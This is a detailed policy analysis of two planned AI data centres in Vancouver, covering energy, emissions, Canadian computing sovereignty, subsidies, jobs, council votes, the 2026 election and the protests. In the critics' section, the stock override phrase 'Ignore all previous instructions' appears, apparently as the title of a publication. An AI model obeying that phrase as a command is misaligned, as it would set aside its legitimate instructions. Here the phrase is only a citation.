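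Electricity used by a data centre can't replace gas elsewhere. LNG Canada, the large export terminal at Kitimat, burns gas to drive its compressors, and many B.C. homes still use gas for heat. Barry Penner of the Energy Futures Institute, an advocacy group, told Fraser Valley Today that more than 7,000 megawatts of projects were waiting for BC Hydro connections. Penner concluded that scarce electricity should support jobs and that homes could keep heating with gas. Environmentalists would choose differently, but both sides assume there is not enough clean power for everyone.

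A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas supplied all the electricity for the two Vancouver centres, the emissions would be roughly 440,000 tonnes a year, or around 0.7 per cent of B.C.'s total. That is close to a worst case. With new wind farms instead, emissions would be near zero, but the centres might open before enough of those farms were running.

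Recovered heat could offset some of these emissions. A gas boiler emits about 0.22 tonnes for each megawatt-hour of heat it delivers. Even if the heating networks used all of the centres' heat to replace gas, they would avoid only about 240,000 tonnes a year, just over half the worst-case emissions. The networks could not use nearly that much heat because of the summer surplus.

The city's heating utility could use heat from the Mount Pleasant data centre to replace at most about 22,000 megawatt-hours a year from sources other than sewage heat, which would save up to 4,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The data centre would cancel that saving if gas plants supplied just over 5 per cent of its electricity. The downtown scheme would benefit the environment overall only if the extra electricity is very clean or the network uses a large share of the heat, though Creative Energy's Kieran McConnell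 called it "a net positive effect on the environment". If the only aim were to burn less gas, a heat pump would be a better use of electricity, because it can deliver about three units of heat for each unit of power.

Some data centres elsewhere in Canada would burn gas directly. A consortium in Alberta plans a 932-megawatt gas plant to serve a data-centre development (Proctor, 2026, *New Gas-Fired Power Plant in Alberta Will Serve Data Center Development*). The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026) describes another Alberta complex, near the town of Olds, with 1.4 gigawatts of gas power. The first plant's capacity would be more than seven times the full load of the Vancouver centres.

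Blocking a data centre in Vancouver would probably increase the amount of gas burned if the same computing moved to Alberta. The work might instead move to Quebec, which also runs mainly on hydro, or not be done at all. The city cannot control which of these happens by imposing a moratorium. For protesters whose main concern is fossil fuels, the Alberta projects are a much better target than an office building in Mount Pleasant.

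## Would the centres help Canada catch up in AI, and who would profit?

The two Vancouver centres could give Canadian companies computing power they now struggle to find, if the owners sold it to them. But the centres would do very little to close Canada's gap with the United States in AI. Nvidia, the American chip designer, would be the most certain to profit, because it would earn money from selling the chips whether or not the centres succeeded.

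### The case for building

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, argued in the Government of Canada release of 11 May that Canada "cannot compete in the AI economy without the infrastructure to back it up". He said building it at home would also keep Canadian data and intellectual property in the country. His parliamentary secretary, the Vancouver MP Taleeb Noormohamed, told Phan Nay in June that businesses needed the computing power to grow and researchers needed it to protect their work. Telus's then chief executive, Darren Entwistle, cited the company's sold-out centre in Rimouski as proof of demand.

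There is good evidence that demand for computing capacity in Canada exceeds supply. The OECD reports that more than 1,000 people and organisations described high prices and scarce domestic capacity as key barriers in a 2024 federal consultation. In 2025 the government offered $300 million to share smaller companies' computing costs, and quickly found that this was far too little. Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab says that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price" (Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, BetaKit).

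A developer usually needs customers to commit to large purchases before a lender will pay for construction. An established foreign company with a strong credit rating can make that commitment, but a Canadian startup often can't. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design Canada's computing strategy, described this to BetaKit as a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

These arguments support data centres in Canada only if Canadian firms can use their capacity. If a Vancouver centre rented all its chips to one large American company, local startups would be no better off.

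### The federal plan

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched in 2026, includes a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund that will invest in promising AI companies and sometimes take shares in them. It also adds $700 million to the programme that shares computing costs. The government expects private investors to pay for most of the new data centres.

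The best-known number in the strategy is the 850 megawatts of new data-centre capacity that private partners "have proposed" by 2030, with room to grow to 2,300. The government was still finalising the deals, and any partner could still drop out, as Telus did in Vancouver. Others have described the figure in firmer terms than the strategy does. Phan Nay called it a commitment to support construction, and BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* reported that the partnerships "will provide" it.

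Bigger projects face the same uncertainty. Bell, Telus's main rival, has a $50 billion plan for Saskatchewan that would start at 300 megawatts and grow to 1,200. The expansion still needs customers, power and approvals, according to *Bell's Saskatchewan AI expansion rests on a memorandum* (Friesen, 2026).

In its November budget, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts. The capacity these companies might use probably overlaps with the 850 megawatts the partners might build, so adding the two figures could count some of it twice.

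The strategy also cites an estimate that Canada's commercial users will need 5,500 megawatts by 2030. This seems high, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 21,000 megawatts for all of Europe by 2031, only about a third as much per person. The Canadian estimate may include a lot of work for foreign customers, because the government expects much of the total to come from large cloud companies that serve both domestic and foreign markets.

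### How far behind is Canada?

*Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure*, a Boston Consulting Group report that Scott cites, puts Canada's AI data-centre capacity at about 300 megawatts and the world's generative-AI capacity in 2025, excluding China, at 19,000 megawatts. Canada's share would be about 1.6 per cent. Its share of the world economy outside China is a little over 2 per cent, so Canada is behind, but not by a huge margin.

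Counts of installed servers show a similar pattern. The totals come from a research note by the bank MUFG, *The AI Weekly* (2026), and the last column divides them by population.

| | Installed servers | Servers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.4 million | 98 |
| China | 21.2 million | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7 million | 39 |
| Germany | 2.5 million | 30 |
| France | 1.6 million | 23 |
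| Canada | 1.2 million | 29 |

In servers per person, Canada is level with Germany and ahead of France and China. However, this includes servers of every kind, and most could not train a large AI model.

The specialised chips are much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group. China's share was about 11 per cent, Europe 2031 reports from Epoch's data. If BCG's figure of 19,000 megawatts for the rest of the world is right, China has roughly 2,300 megawatts, or eight times Canada's capacity for 34 times as many people. The American companies' share counts chips they own anywhere, including in Canada, so it is a better measure of who controls the machines than of where they are.

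Canada can't realistically catch up with the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

Canada would struggle even to keep its present share, because other countries are building too. BCG expects demand outside China to reach 119,000 megawatts by 2030. If Canada added all 850 megawatts and nothing else, it would have 1,150 megawatts, or about 1 per cent of that. Foreign-owned centres such as Meta's in Alberta would raise the total but would not make Canada less dependent on foreign companies.

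Electricity may limit data centre construction more than money does. Seitlheko, an economist at TD Bank, argues in *Data Centers in a Grid Constrained World* (2026) that grid limits will make large data centres hard to accommodate in the near term. Many other countries have the same problem, so Canada could still gain an advantage by connecting projects faster than they do.

### What would 150 megawatts add?

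The British Columbia cluster's 150 megawatts would increase Canada's present AI capacity by half and equal about 18 per cent of the 850 megawatts that the partners have proposed. But Telus did not plan to reach 150 megawatts until 2032, two years after the federal date. It had already secured 85 megawatts, or 10 per cent of the federal figure of 850 megawatts, so the cluster would probably have contributed between 10 and 18 per cent by 2030.

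Telus's withdrawal splits that contribution. The Government of Canada's call for proposals, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, was for projects of more than 100 megawatts in total. The Kamloops centre, at 25 megawatts, would fall far short of that on its own, and the West Georgia Street centre, at 100, would be right at the threshold. It isn't clear whether Westbank and its new partners could take Telus's place in the programme.

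The cluster is small by world standards. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The cluster's three sites together would have less than a sixth of that.

The three sites would hold about 75,500 chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, and says it has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Even if each chip at the three sites did the work of four H100s, the world would take less than a week at that growth rate to add as much computing power as all three sites combined.

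But most Canadian companies don't need anything like Colossus 2. They adapt existing models or run them for customers, which takes far fewer chips. The federal cost-sharing programme supports computing bills of up to $5 million. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, that would rent about 190 chips for a year. The Vancouver centres' 63,000 chips could serve more than 300 companies with bills that large. This would be a real improvement for Canadian startups, but it would hardly change Canada's position in the world.

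### How sovereign would they be?

Ottawa's strategy calls for infrastructure that is under Canadian control and law and does not depend on platforms a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. The Vancouver centres would meet some of these requirements.

| | Who controls it | Canadian? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Westbank, with Allied Properties at West Georgia Street | Yes |
| Electricity | BC Hydro | Yes |
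| Operation | Telus until November, now partners Westbank has not named | Yes, according to Westbank |
| Chips | Nvidia designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them | No |
| Customers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access to data | Canadian courts, and sometimes American ones | Partly |

The centres' weakest point is their dependence on foreign chips. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chips already in Vancouver would keep working under an American export ban, but the centres would need new ones every few years, along with software support. No Canadian company can replace either supplier soon, so every "sovereign" centre in the country has this problem.

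American law could also reach some of the data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant can make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. A Vancouver centre run by Amazon or Microsoft would clearly fall under that law. A Canadian operator is safer, but one that does business in the United States, as Telus does, could still face an order if an American court had jurisdiction over it. The risk therefore depends on the nationality of Westbank's new partners, their American operations, and any American cloud software their customers use.

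Canadian-owned data centres won't necessarily serve Canadian customers. The federal government requested proposals for centres that would serve "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients", but a non-binding memorandum doesn't oblige an owner to do so. Developers can choose their buyers while computing power is scarce, and the startups that most need it are the riskiest customers. BetaKit reported that foreign companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are already buying up space in Canadian data centres.

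Even with these gaps, a Canadian-run centre would improve on what most customers use now. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85 per cent of Canada's public cloud market, according to a Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project report cited in Q107's *Canada unveils AI strategy with plans for widespread adoption, data centres*. A hospital that moved patient records from one of those companies to a Canadian operator would reduce its exposure to American law. It would gain much less by moving them to a centre in Canada run by an American company.

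### Where could public money come in?

The federal government announced the Telus project without committing anything to it, and there is no sign of a direct grant since. But Ottawa has other ways to help that could be worth more than a grant.

The government can make banks more willing to lend to a centre by signing an offtake agreement, in which it promises to buy some of the centre's capacity, or by providing a backstop, in which it guarantees a loan or another company's promise to buy. A backstop costs the public nothing if the centre succeeds, and the owners keep the profits, but taxpayers lose money if it fails.

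Developers want such help. In November 2025 Solomon described "lots of requests for the government to backstop" projects, according to The Logic, but signalled that Ottawa would not underwrite the whole sector. The 2025 budget also allowed the $45 billion Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal lender, to invest in data centres. A year later the government chose backstops and offtake agreements to deliver its 500-megawatt promise. Scott reported that Ottawa seemed likely to pool startups and guarantee their purchases. That would directly address the startups' credit problem and, if it worked, ensure that Canadian companies got the computing power.

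The AI Compute Access Fund already subsidises data centres indirectly by paying part of their customers' computing bills. Since November it has covered up to 80 per cent of a company's bill at a Canadian-owned provider and up to 50 per cent at any other, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026).

This gives Canadian providers a lot of room to raise prices. One could charge up to two and a half times as much as a foreign competitor without costing the customer more. Under the previous rule, which covered 67 per cent at Canadian providers, the limit was about one and a half times. Some of a subsidy meant for startups could therefore end up with Telus, which still runs Kamloops and Rimouski, or with Westbank's partners. Solomon has openly described a wider aim, saying that the policy helps create demand for Canadian-owned infrastructure.

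So far the fund has promised about $118 million of its $1 billion to 89 companies, an average of $1.3 million each. If the rest all went to Canadian providers, it would cover 80 per cent of about $1.1 billion in computing. At $3 per chip-hour, that much computing would fill the two Vancouver centres for about eight months.

### Who would make money?

Neither Telus nor Westbank has published accounts for the two centres, so any estimate of their profit is rough. Bell's Saskatchewan plan would cost about $42 million a megawatt. At that rate, the Vancouver centres would cost about $5.3 billion, most of it for chips and other computing equipment. Much of the money would leave Canada before the centres had any customers.

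Renting out all 63,000 chips day and night at $3 an hour each would bring in about $1.7 billion a year. If the equipment cost $4 billion and lasted five years, the owner would have to set aside $800 million a year to replace it. Electricity would cost roughly $80 million a year at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. That would leave around $800 million for interest, staff, rent and profit. If the rental price fell by half, the owner would lose money even before paying interest, staff and rent.

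Galea and Castaldo reported that the analysts were worried about Entwistle's plan to buy the chips, and these figures help explain why. If Telus provided only building shells, as it is now considering, someone else would bear the risk that the chips lose their value. Telus was also less able to absorb a loss, because its debts were growing and its share price had fallen nearly 25 per cent between the start of 2026 and mid-November.

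Westbank's interest is mainly in property, because data centres would give it a use for two sites where offices are hard to fill. It could also benefit from its stake in Creative Energy. If its partners buy the chips, Westbank could earn steady rent with much less exposure to changes in the price of computing.

Other Canadians would share in the profits. BCG expects opportunities for telecommunications companies, electricity and gas businesses, and institutional investors, including many workers' pension funds. BCG advises companies in these industries, which gives it a reason to be optimistic.

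The public would have a weaker claim on the profits. Even if BC Hydro's 10 per cent premium applied to all the centres' power, it would add only $8 million, about half a per cent of the revenue in this example, to an $80 million bill. If computing stays this valuable, the province could charge much more for scarce power without making the centres unprofitable, although developers might then prefer another province.

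### Jobs

Firm job figures for the two Vancouver centres are hard to find. Construction at the West Georgia Street site would employ many people for a few years. Once built, a data centre mostly needs technicians, guards and maintenance workers. Centres of this size typically employ dozens of people, perhaps more than a hundred with contractors.

The 77,000-square-foot East 5th Avenue building could hold nearly 400 office workers at 200 square feet each, many more people than it would hold as a data centre. This is a fair objection to using central land for servers, though it is weaker if the offices would otherwise stay empty.

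The government's strategy aims for up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 through "the adoption of AI" across the economy. A company in Vancouver can adopt AI that runs on servers in Quebec or Oregon, so few of those jobs depend on where the data centres are.

Protesters also expect AI to destroy jobs. The North Star's *Protesters oppose new data centres in Vancouver* noted that Telus had offered voluntary severance to 700 workers early in 2026, as part of a plan to shrink its Canadian workforce over several years. The offer made Telus's promises about Canadian prosperity less convincing, but it isn't evidence that AI had replaced those workers.

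### The critics' case

James Choi, the recent graduate who marched in May, told The North Star that billionaires put profit ahead of people and that AI would widen the wealth gap. Carney raised a similar concern when he launched the strategy, asking whether AI would improve the lives of all Canadians "or benefit only a few", according to the transcript in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*.

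The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, published two fuller versions of the argument two days before the October march. In the first, *Resisting the data centre invasion*, Enoch (2026) wrote that developers used to expect communities to offer them tax concessions, subsidies and lighter regulation. He argued that developers promise communities benefits instead now that the public is resisting, but that they and their government allies are still trying to get around the public.

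Enoch's warning about promises applies to a federal pledge that 23 companies, including Bell, Google and Meta, signed in September. They pledged that their data centres would not raise power prices or waste water (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*). Such a pledge does little for households unless someone can enforce it. Enoch's point about tax concessions fits Vancouver less well, since there is no public evidence that the city or province offered Westbank any.

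In the second article, published in *Ignore all previous instructions*, Jay (2026) attacks the idea of catching up. Jay argues that investors need the public to believe that AI is inevitable and that anyone who hesitates will fall behind, because this story keeps money and political support flowing to them. Noormohamed's remark to Phan Nay that "data centres are getting built" is a good example of the language Jay has in mind. But the story may still be partly true even if it serves investors, because Canadian startups do have difficulty finding chips.

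Guillaume Beaumier, a scholar who supports more Canadian computing power, raises a different objection in his column *Canada needs to develop its own AI computing power* (reposted by QOSHE, 2026). He warns that Canada could spend billions "funding its own dependence" if foreign companies control most of the data centres. The 80 per cent rate for Canadian providers partly addresses this concern, but the fund still pays half the bill at foreign ones, and even a Canadian provider will send much of the money on to Nvidia.

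The federal strategy may contain the best argument against treating data centres as the way to catch up. It reports that only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and that Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy. It concludes that "low literacy and low trust" are holding back adoption. More chips in Vancouver would not fix either problem, and forcing a data centre on an unwilling neighbourhood could reduce trust further. The counterargument is that companies building AI have different needs from companies using it, and the builders are short of computing power.

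Hemmadi (2026) reported that the government is offering $890 million towards a public supercomputer for researchers and companies. Like the commercial centres, it would need foreign chips and a lot of electricity, so it would not satisfy people who oppose AI itself. But it could give university research or small firms priority over the highest-paying customers, which a commercial centre has little reason to do.

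The complaint about profit is strongest when the public takes the risk and private owners keep the gains. No such deal exists for the Vancouver centres, but Ottawa could now make one. If it guarantees loans for Westbank's new partners, it could require them to reserve capacity for Canadian startups and give the public part of the profits. It already plans to take shares in some of the AI companies it funds.

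## What have the protests changed?

The protests helped to delay the Mount Pleasant data centre, and in November a new city council told staff to write rules for approving such projects. But nobody has cancelled either Vancouver project, and the city has no moratorium. The province set its limits on electricity for AI before the campaign began, so the protests did not cause them.

### Who can stop a data centre?

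| | What it can permit or refuse | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| City of Vancouver | Rezoning, development and building permits, business licences | No decision on Mount Pleasant, staff working on new rules |
| British Columbia | Electricity from BC Hydro, and the city's own legal powers | Limits on power for AI in force |
| Federal government | Funding, loan guarantees, contracts to buy computing | No known funding for the Vancouver centres |

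The city has the most direct control. The council can refuse or delay a rezoning because no owner has a right to one, but it has much less freedom to refuse a permit for something the zoning already allows.

The province could overrule the city, because the city gets its powers from a provincial law, the Vancouver Charter. The province can also keep an industry out by refusing it electricity, and in 2025 it moved to permanently bar new cryptocurrency mines from connecting to BC Hydro's grid. It could do much the same to AI data centres if it wanted the province-wide moratorium proposed by the BC Greens.

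The federal government can decide whether to help pay for an ordinary building in a city, though it can't approve or block one. That decision matters a great deal to a developer looking for loans.

### The July votes

In July, the council dealt with two separate data-centre questions: Westbank's application to rezone the Mount Pleasant building, and Maloney's motion, seconded by Orr, for rules that would cover data centres across the city.

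The rezoning came up first, on 14 July. Maloney tried to send the staff report to the next day's committee meeting, where her own motion was on the agenda. Seven members voted against that, according to the City of Vancouver's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026). The council then sent the application to a public hearing, with Orr and the Green councillor Pete Fry opposed and Maloney abstaining. Fishman reports that the hearing was planned for 23 July.

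On 15 July the committee, which has the same members as the council, heard 21 speakers on Maloney's motion. All of them supported it, but it lost. The City of Vancouver's *Report to Council* (2026) lists seven opponents, Mayor Ken Sim and six councillors, all elected in 2022 with Sim's party, ABC. Fry was absent, which leaves Maloney, Orr and Rebecca Bligh in favour and matches the reported count of 7 to 3.

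Most of Lucy Maloney's motion would have told staff to study possible rules, starting with the independent impact assessments. Staff would also have checked whether the noise by-law dealt properly with the constant low hum of cooling equipment, and looked for ways to secure public benefits, perhaps through larger developer contributions. The motion contained no moratorium, and the idea that this was a vote on a pause probably comes from headlines such as Daily Hive's *Lucy Maloney wants to press pause on Vancouver's AI data centres*.

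One clause of the motion would have effectively paused plans for a single building, in Mount Pleasant, by requiring staff to report on the main proposals before the council scheduled any decision on it. The motion described the conversion of 175 West Cordova Street, downtown, as an AI data-centre project already going ahead, and asked only for a review of noise complaints and other effects on the neighbours.

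The majority was keen to attract technology companies. At the same meeting, it backed a motion by ABC councillor Mike Klassen to explore a "flagship" innovation hub for startups and investors. Only Maloney and Orr voted against it. Maloney said the motion presented "a business case" without securing meaningful public benefits, according to the Asian Pacific Post's *Vancouver’s AI Data Centre Divide Deepens*.

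On 21 July, the council reversed its 14 July decision on the rezoning. Lisa Dominato of ABC first proposed moving the hearing to a later date, but withdrew the motion. The council instead reopened the decision, and Brian Montague, also of ABC, proposed returning the application to staff for more public consultation. Orr seconded the motion, and everyone present voted in favour. Sim was absent.

Sending the application back helped the campaign more than a new hearing date would have, because staff now had to consult the public again before the council could decide. But the gain was narrow, as the ABC councillors who sent it back had voted against city-wide impact assessments six days earlier, and there is no sign that they had changed their minds about data centres.

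### What caused the delay?

Yi-Kieran told Fishman that the reversal "shows that turning out works". Orr agreed that the public had succeeded in delaying the hearing but attributed the delay mainly to "fortunate timing". He said the council hadn't sat during the World Cup, so an unusual number of applications reached it at once, several with long lists of speakers.

The City of Vancouver minutes support what Orr said about the backlog. On 14 July the council added meeting times on four days, including a Saturday, and lengthened others. The city clerk had warned that even the reserve dates fell well short of the time required. Of the earlier meetings whose minutes councillors approved that day, only a budget committee meeting on 6 July took place after 10 June, which is consistent with a break for the tournament.

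But a backlog alone would have affected every application. The council sent five rezonings to public hearings on 14 July, including one for the data centre and one for three downtown towers of up to 79 storeys, with more than 1,500 homes. By 21 July it had taken back only the data centre rezoning.

The motion returned the rezoning application to staff because of the volume of council business and the "unusually high level of public interest". Staff had recommended a hearing because so many people had written in, although the Vancouver Charter allowed the council to decide this rezoning without one. If only a few people had written, the council could have voted on the application that month.

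Public pressure therefore meant a long hearing, and the backlog left little time for one. Both mattered, but the pressure seems more important because the other four rezonings faced the same calendar. The election may also have played a part. It was three months away, and councillors had an obvious reason to avoid an evening of angry speeches, though none cited it.

### Did data centres decide the election?

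The municipal election on 17 October removed Sim and almost wiped out his party on the council.

| Party | Position on AI data centres | Council seats won |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | Moratorium | 4 |
| Green Party of Vancouver | No official position as of August | 4, and the mayor |
| OneCity | Its councillor, Maloney, proposed impact assessments | 1 |
| ABC | Its members voted down Maloney's motion | 1 |
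| TEAM for a Livable Vancouver | Moratorium | 0 |

Fry became the city's first Green mayor with more than 98,000 votes, about 31,000 more than Sim, according to The Canadian Press' *Vancouver progressives take power as Green Pete Fry is elected mayor* (2026). COPE's Stephanie Allen and OneCity's William Azaroff had dropped out of the mayoral race to help him. About 209,000 people voted, 36 per cent more than in 2022.

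Two of the campaign's closest allies won council seats. Orr came first in the race with more than 83,000 votes, and Yi-Kieran was elected for the first time. Only three of the ten councillors (Orr, Maloney and Klassen) had served on the previous council, according to *Vancouverites elect almost entirely new slate of city councillors* (Jäger, 2026).

There is little evidence that the election result was a vote against data centres. TEAM supported a moratorium and won nothing, while the Greens, who had no official position going into late summer, took the mayor's office and four seats. If the issue had swayed many voters, TEAM should have gained from it. Orr told Jäger that voters had rejected "fear and division tactics" and wanted hope, and did not mention AI.

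Voters in Surrey also voted out their mayor that night, according to CTV News' *Incumbents ousted in B.C.’s two biggest cities* (2026), though neither of the planned centres is there. Sim also had other problems, including a defamation suit from Orr, whom he had falsely accused of handing out illegal drugs.

The campaign may still have helped COPE slightly by giving it volunteers and thousands of petition signatures. Without a poll that asked people why they voted as they did, nobody can say how much it helped.

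### What the new council has done

The new councillors took office on 2 November and had 11 motions ready by the 13th, according to Daily Hive's *Vancouver City Council's first 11 motions signal a strong change in direction* (2026). On 18 November they passed a revised version of the motion that had failed in July.

Jäger reports that staff must now "urgently develop" a public impact requirement for data centres. In July, they would only have had to report on how to develop one. Applicants will have to pay for an impact assessment before rezoning or permitting can begin. The assessment will cover environmental effects and compare the jobs a data centre provides with those from other industrial uses of the same land.

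The jobs comparison could be awkward for developers because a data centre needs few workers once it opens. Maloney made the same point to the council and added that the benefits to a host community often fall short of investors' returns "by a long shot".

Nobody voted against the motion, not even Klassen, who had opposed the July version and is now ABC's only councillor. Krüg, the industry's local representative, didn't fight it either, calling people's concerns legitimate and suggesting that the council judge each project by whether the harm is acceptable and whether the public shares in the returns.

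Yi-Kieran added an amendment asking staff to define AI data centres separately from ordinary data storage. This would fix one of the neighbours' main complaints about Mount Pleasant, that the city's notices had described an AI data centre as "Bulk Data Storage". The amendment is probably the clearest link between the marches and city policy. Yi-Kieran had spoken at the first march as a candidate six months earlier.

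The council has still not adopted the moratorium that COPE campaigned on. COPE has four of the eleven votes, counting the mayor's, so it would need at least two more from the Greens, OneCity or ABC. An assessment is also weaker than a moratorium. It can show that a project would be noisy or use a lot of water, but the council would still have to reject the project to stop it.

Orr's motion on the city's own use of AI has moved more slowly. Orr introduced it on 21 July, but an ABC councillor used a procedural rule to postpone it to the 18 November meeting. The motion would give staff 90 days to write a policy, with a ban on entering city information into unapproved AI tools. It isn't clear whether the council has voted on it.

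### Where the two projects stand

The Mount Pleasant application is still pending. *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns* (Dellplain, 2026) reports that another round of public consultation was approaching in late November and that the city hoped to have some guidelines for data centres. There is no public date for a hearing or a vote.

Much depends on whether the new rules or the decision on the building comes first. The July motion named Mount Pleasant and required staff to report before the council decided. The November requirement applies before a rezoning begins, but Westbank applied for this one in September 2025. The council could still ask for an assessment, since it is free to refuse the rezoning, but Westbank might argue that the new rules shouldn't apply to an old application.

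Westbank's larger centre, on West Georgia Street, may need only permits, not rezoning. The council already rezoned that site for Westbank's earlier office plan, and Maloney's July motion referred to "permitting approval" there but "rezoning" for Mount Pleasant. But if the site's zoning doesn't list data storage as an allowed use, the council would have to amend it. Westbank had not applied for the new design by late July, so the question may not have come up formally.

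The campaign's main success so far has been in a rezoning, which elected councillors decide. City staff or a permit board normally decide on development permits without a council vote, so a 100-megawatt centre that needed only permits would be harder to stop, even with a sympathetic council. The November requirement would help in such a case because it also covers permits.

The protests may also have contributed to Telus's withdrawal. The delay made it impossible to open Mount Pleasant in 2026, and the election replaced a friendly majority with a sceptical one. Telus confirmed its exit four weeks later. The timing fits the unnamed source's claim that a lack of local support was to blame, but it fits the new chief executive's search for cheaper projects equally well. Local opposition probably made the Vancouver centres an easy choice when Telus was deciding what to drop.

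Westbank's financial trouble and lack of an announced partner could delay construction for a long time, whatever the council decides. Daily Hive has also reported that a court appointed a receiver, who takes control of a property on behalf of creditors, for another Westbank site downtown.

### Do the provincial power limits apply?

AI projects and other data centres are competing for 400 megawatts, which may not be a lasting cap. When the province announced the plan in October 2025, it described the figure as a target for every two years, so it could offer more in a later round.

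The limits did not apply to the 85 megawatts Telus had already secured, but it is unclear how much of that power Westbank can use now that Telus has left.

If Telus kept the 20 megawatts it plans to use at Kamloops and BC Hydro let Westbank take over the remaining 65, the two Vancouver centres would still be 61 megawatts short of their planned 126. Westbank would have enough for the Mount Pleasant centre and about two-fifths of the West Georgia Street centre.

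If Westbank inherited nothing, it would need all 126 megawatts from the competition. That is 42 per cent of the 300 megawatts on offer to AI projects, but below the 145-megawatt limit for a single project.

If Westbank had to start again and compete for power, it would also have to pay the premium rate and accept cuts in supply during shortages. Those terms may not have applied to Telus's original 85 megawatts, so protesters who worry about household bills would be better off if they applied to Westbank.

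The campaign has had no visible effect on these rules. The province opened the competition in January, four months before the first march, and there is no sign that it has tightened the limits since. The new Conservative government could raise or lower them.

### Hamilton's failed moratorium

Hamilton, Ontario, looked like a model for Vancouver in June, when its council voted 15 to 1 to advance a one-year pause on new data centres. Brad Clark, the only councillor opposed, wanted an exemption for smaller research centres, according to 610 CKTB's *Hamilton data centre pause survives first council vote, exemption rejected* (2026). McMaster Innovation Park, which hoped to build such a centre with s2e Technologies, had drafted the exemption, but the council rejected it 14 to 2.

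Hamilton's council voted down a proposed one-year pause on AI data centres by 10 to 6 on 15 July, the same day that Maloney's motion failed in Vancouver. The pause would have been the first in Canada. The Canadian Press' *Hamilton city council rejects one-year pause on AI data centres* (2026) reported that supporters had seen it as a possible model for other cities.

The change came partly because Mayor Andrea Horwath and other opponents feared that a freeze would put more than $2 billion in provincial and federal technology investment at risk, according to Water Canada's *Hamilton Council rejects landmark data centre pause*. After receiving legal advice in private, councillors also worried that a sweeping moratorium might not survive a court challenge.

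According to 105.9 The Region's *Hamilton city council rejects one-year pause on AI data centres* (2026), the lawyers also advised that the McMaster-led project would be exempt from the pause. Hamilton could therefore have taken on the legal and financial risk without stopping a project already in the works. Haché's proposed pause on hyperscale centres has a similar gap, since it would not cover Mount Pleasant.

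Vancouver's council is in a stronger position on Mount Pleasant because it can stop the building without a moratorium, by leaving the zoning as it is. A city-wide ban on permits could face the same kind of legal trouble as Hamilton's pause, which may be a good reason to write the assessment rules first.

### Protests after 3 October

The best-documented protest since the October march was a small one at the University of British Columbia on 29 October. A poster called on people to bring pots and pans to the Nest, the student union building, "to drown out the global AI summit". The listed speakers at the two-day event came from industry and universities, and included an executive from the chip company AMD and Diana Fox Carney, a policy adviser who is married to the prime minister.

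Charles Menzies, a professor at the university, walked past around noon. In *Pots and Pans and the AI Summit in the NEST*, Menzies (2026) describes about a dozen people outside, some waving Palestinian flags, and a speaker in a dunce cap with a bullhorn. Inside the building, music from a Day of the Dead booth was so loud that nobody could hear them.

Menzies missed the start, so more people may have been there earlier. The account doesn't name the organisers or mention Vancouver's data centres. A small weekday protest on a campus at the edge of the city is also a poor guide to the strength of No AI Vancouver. Menzies agreed with the protesters that corporate AI promoters shouldn't be left in charge, but thought making noise outside was the wrong way to challenge them.
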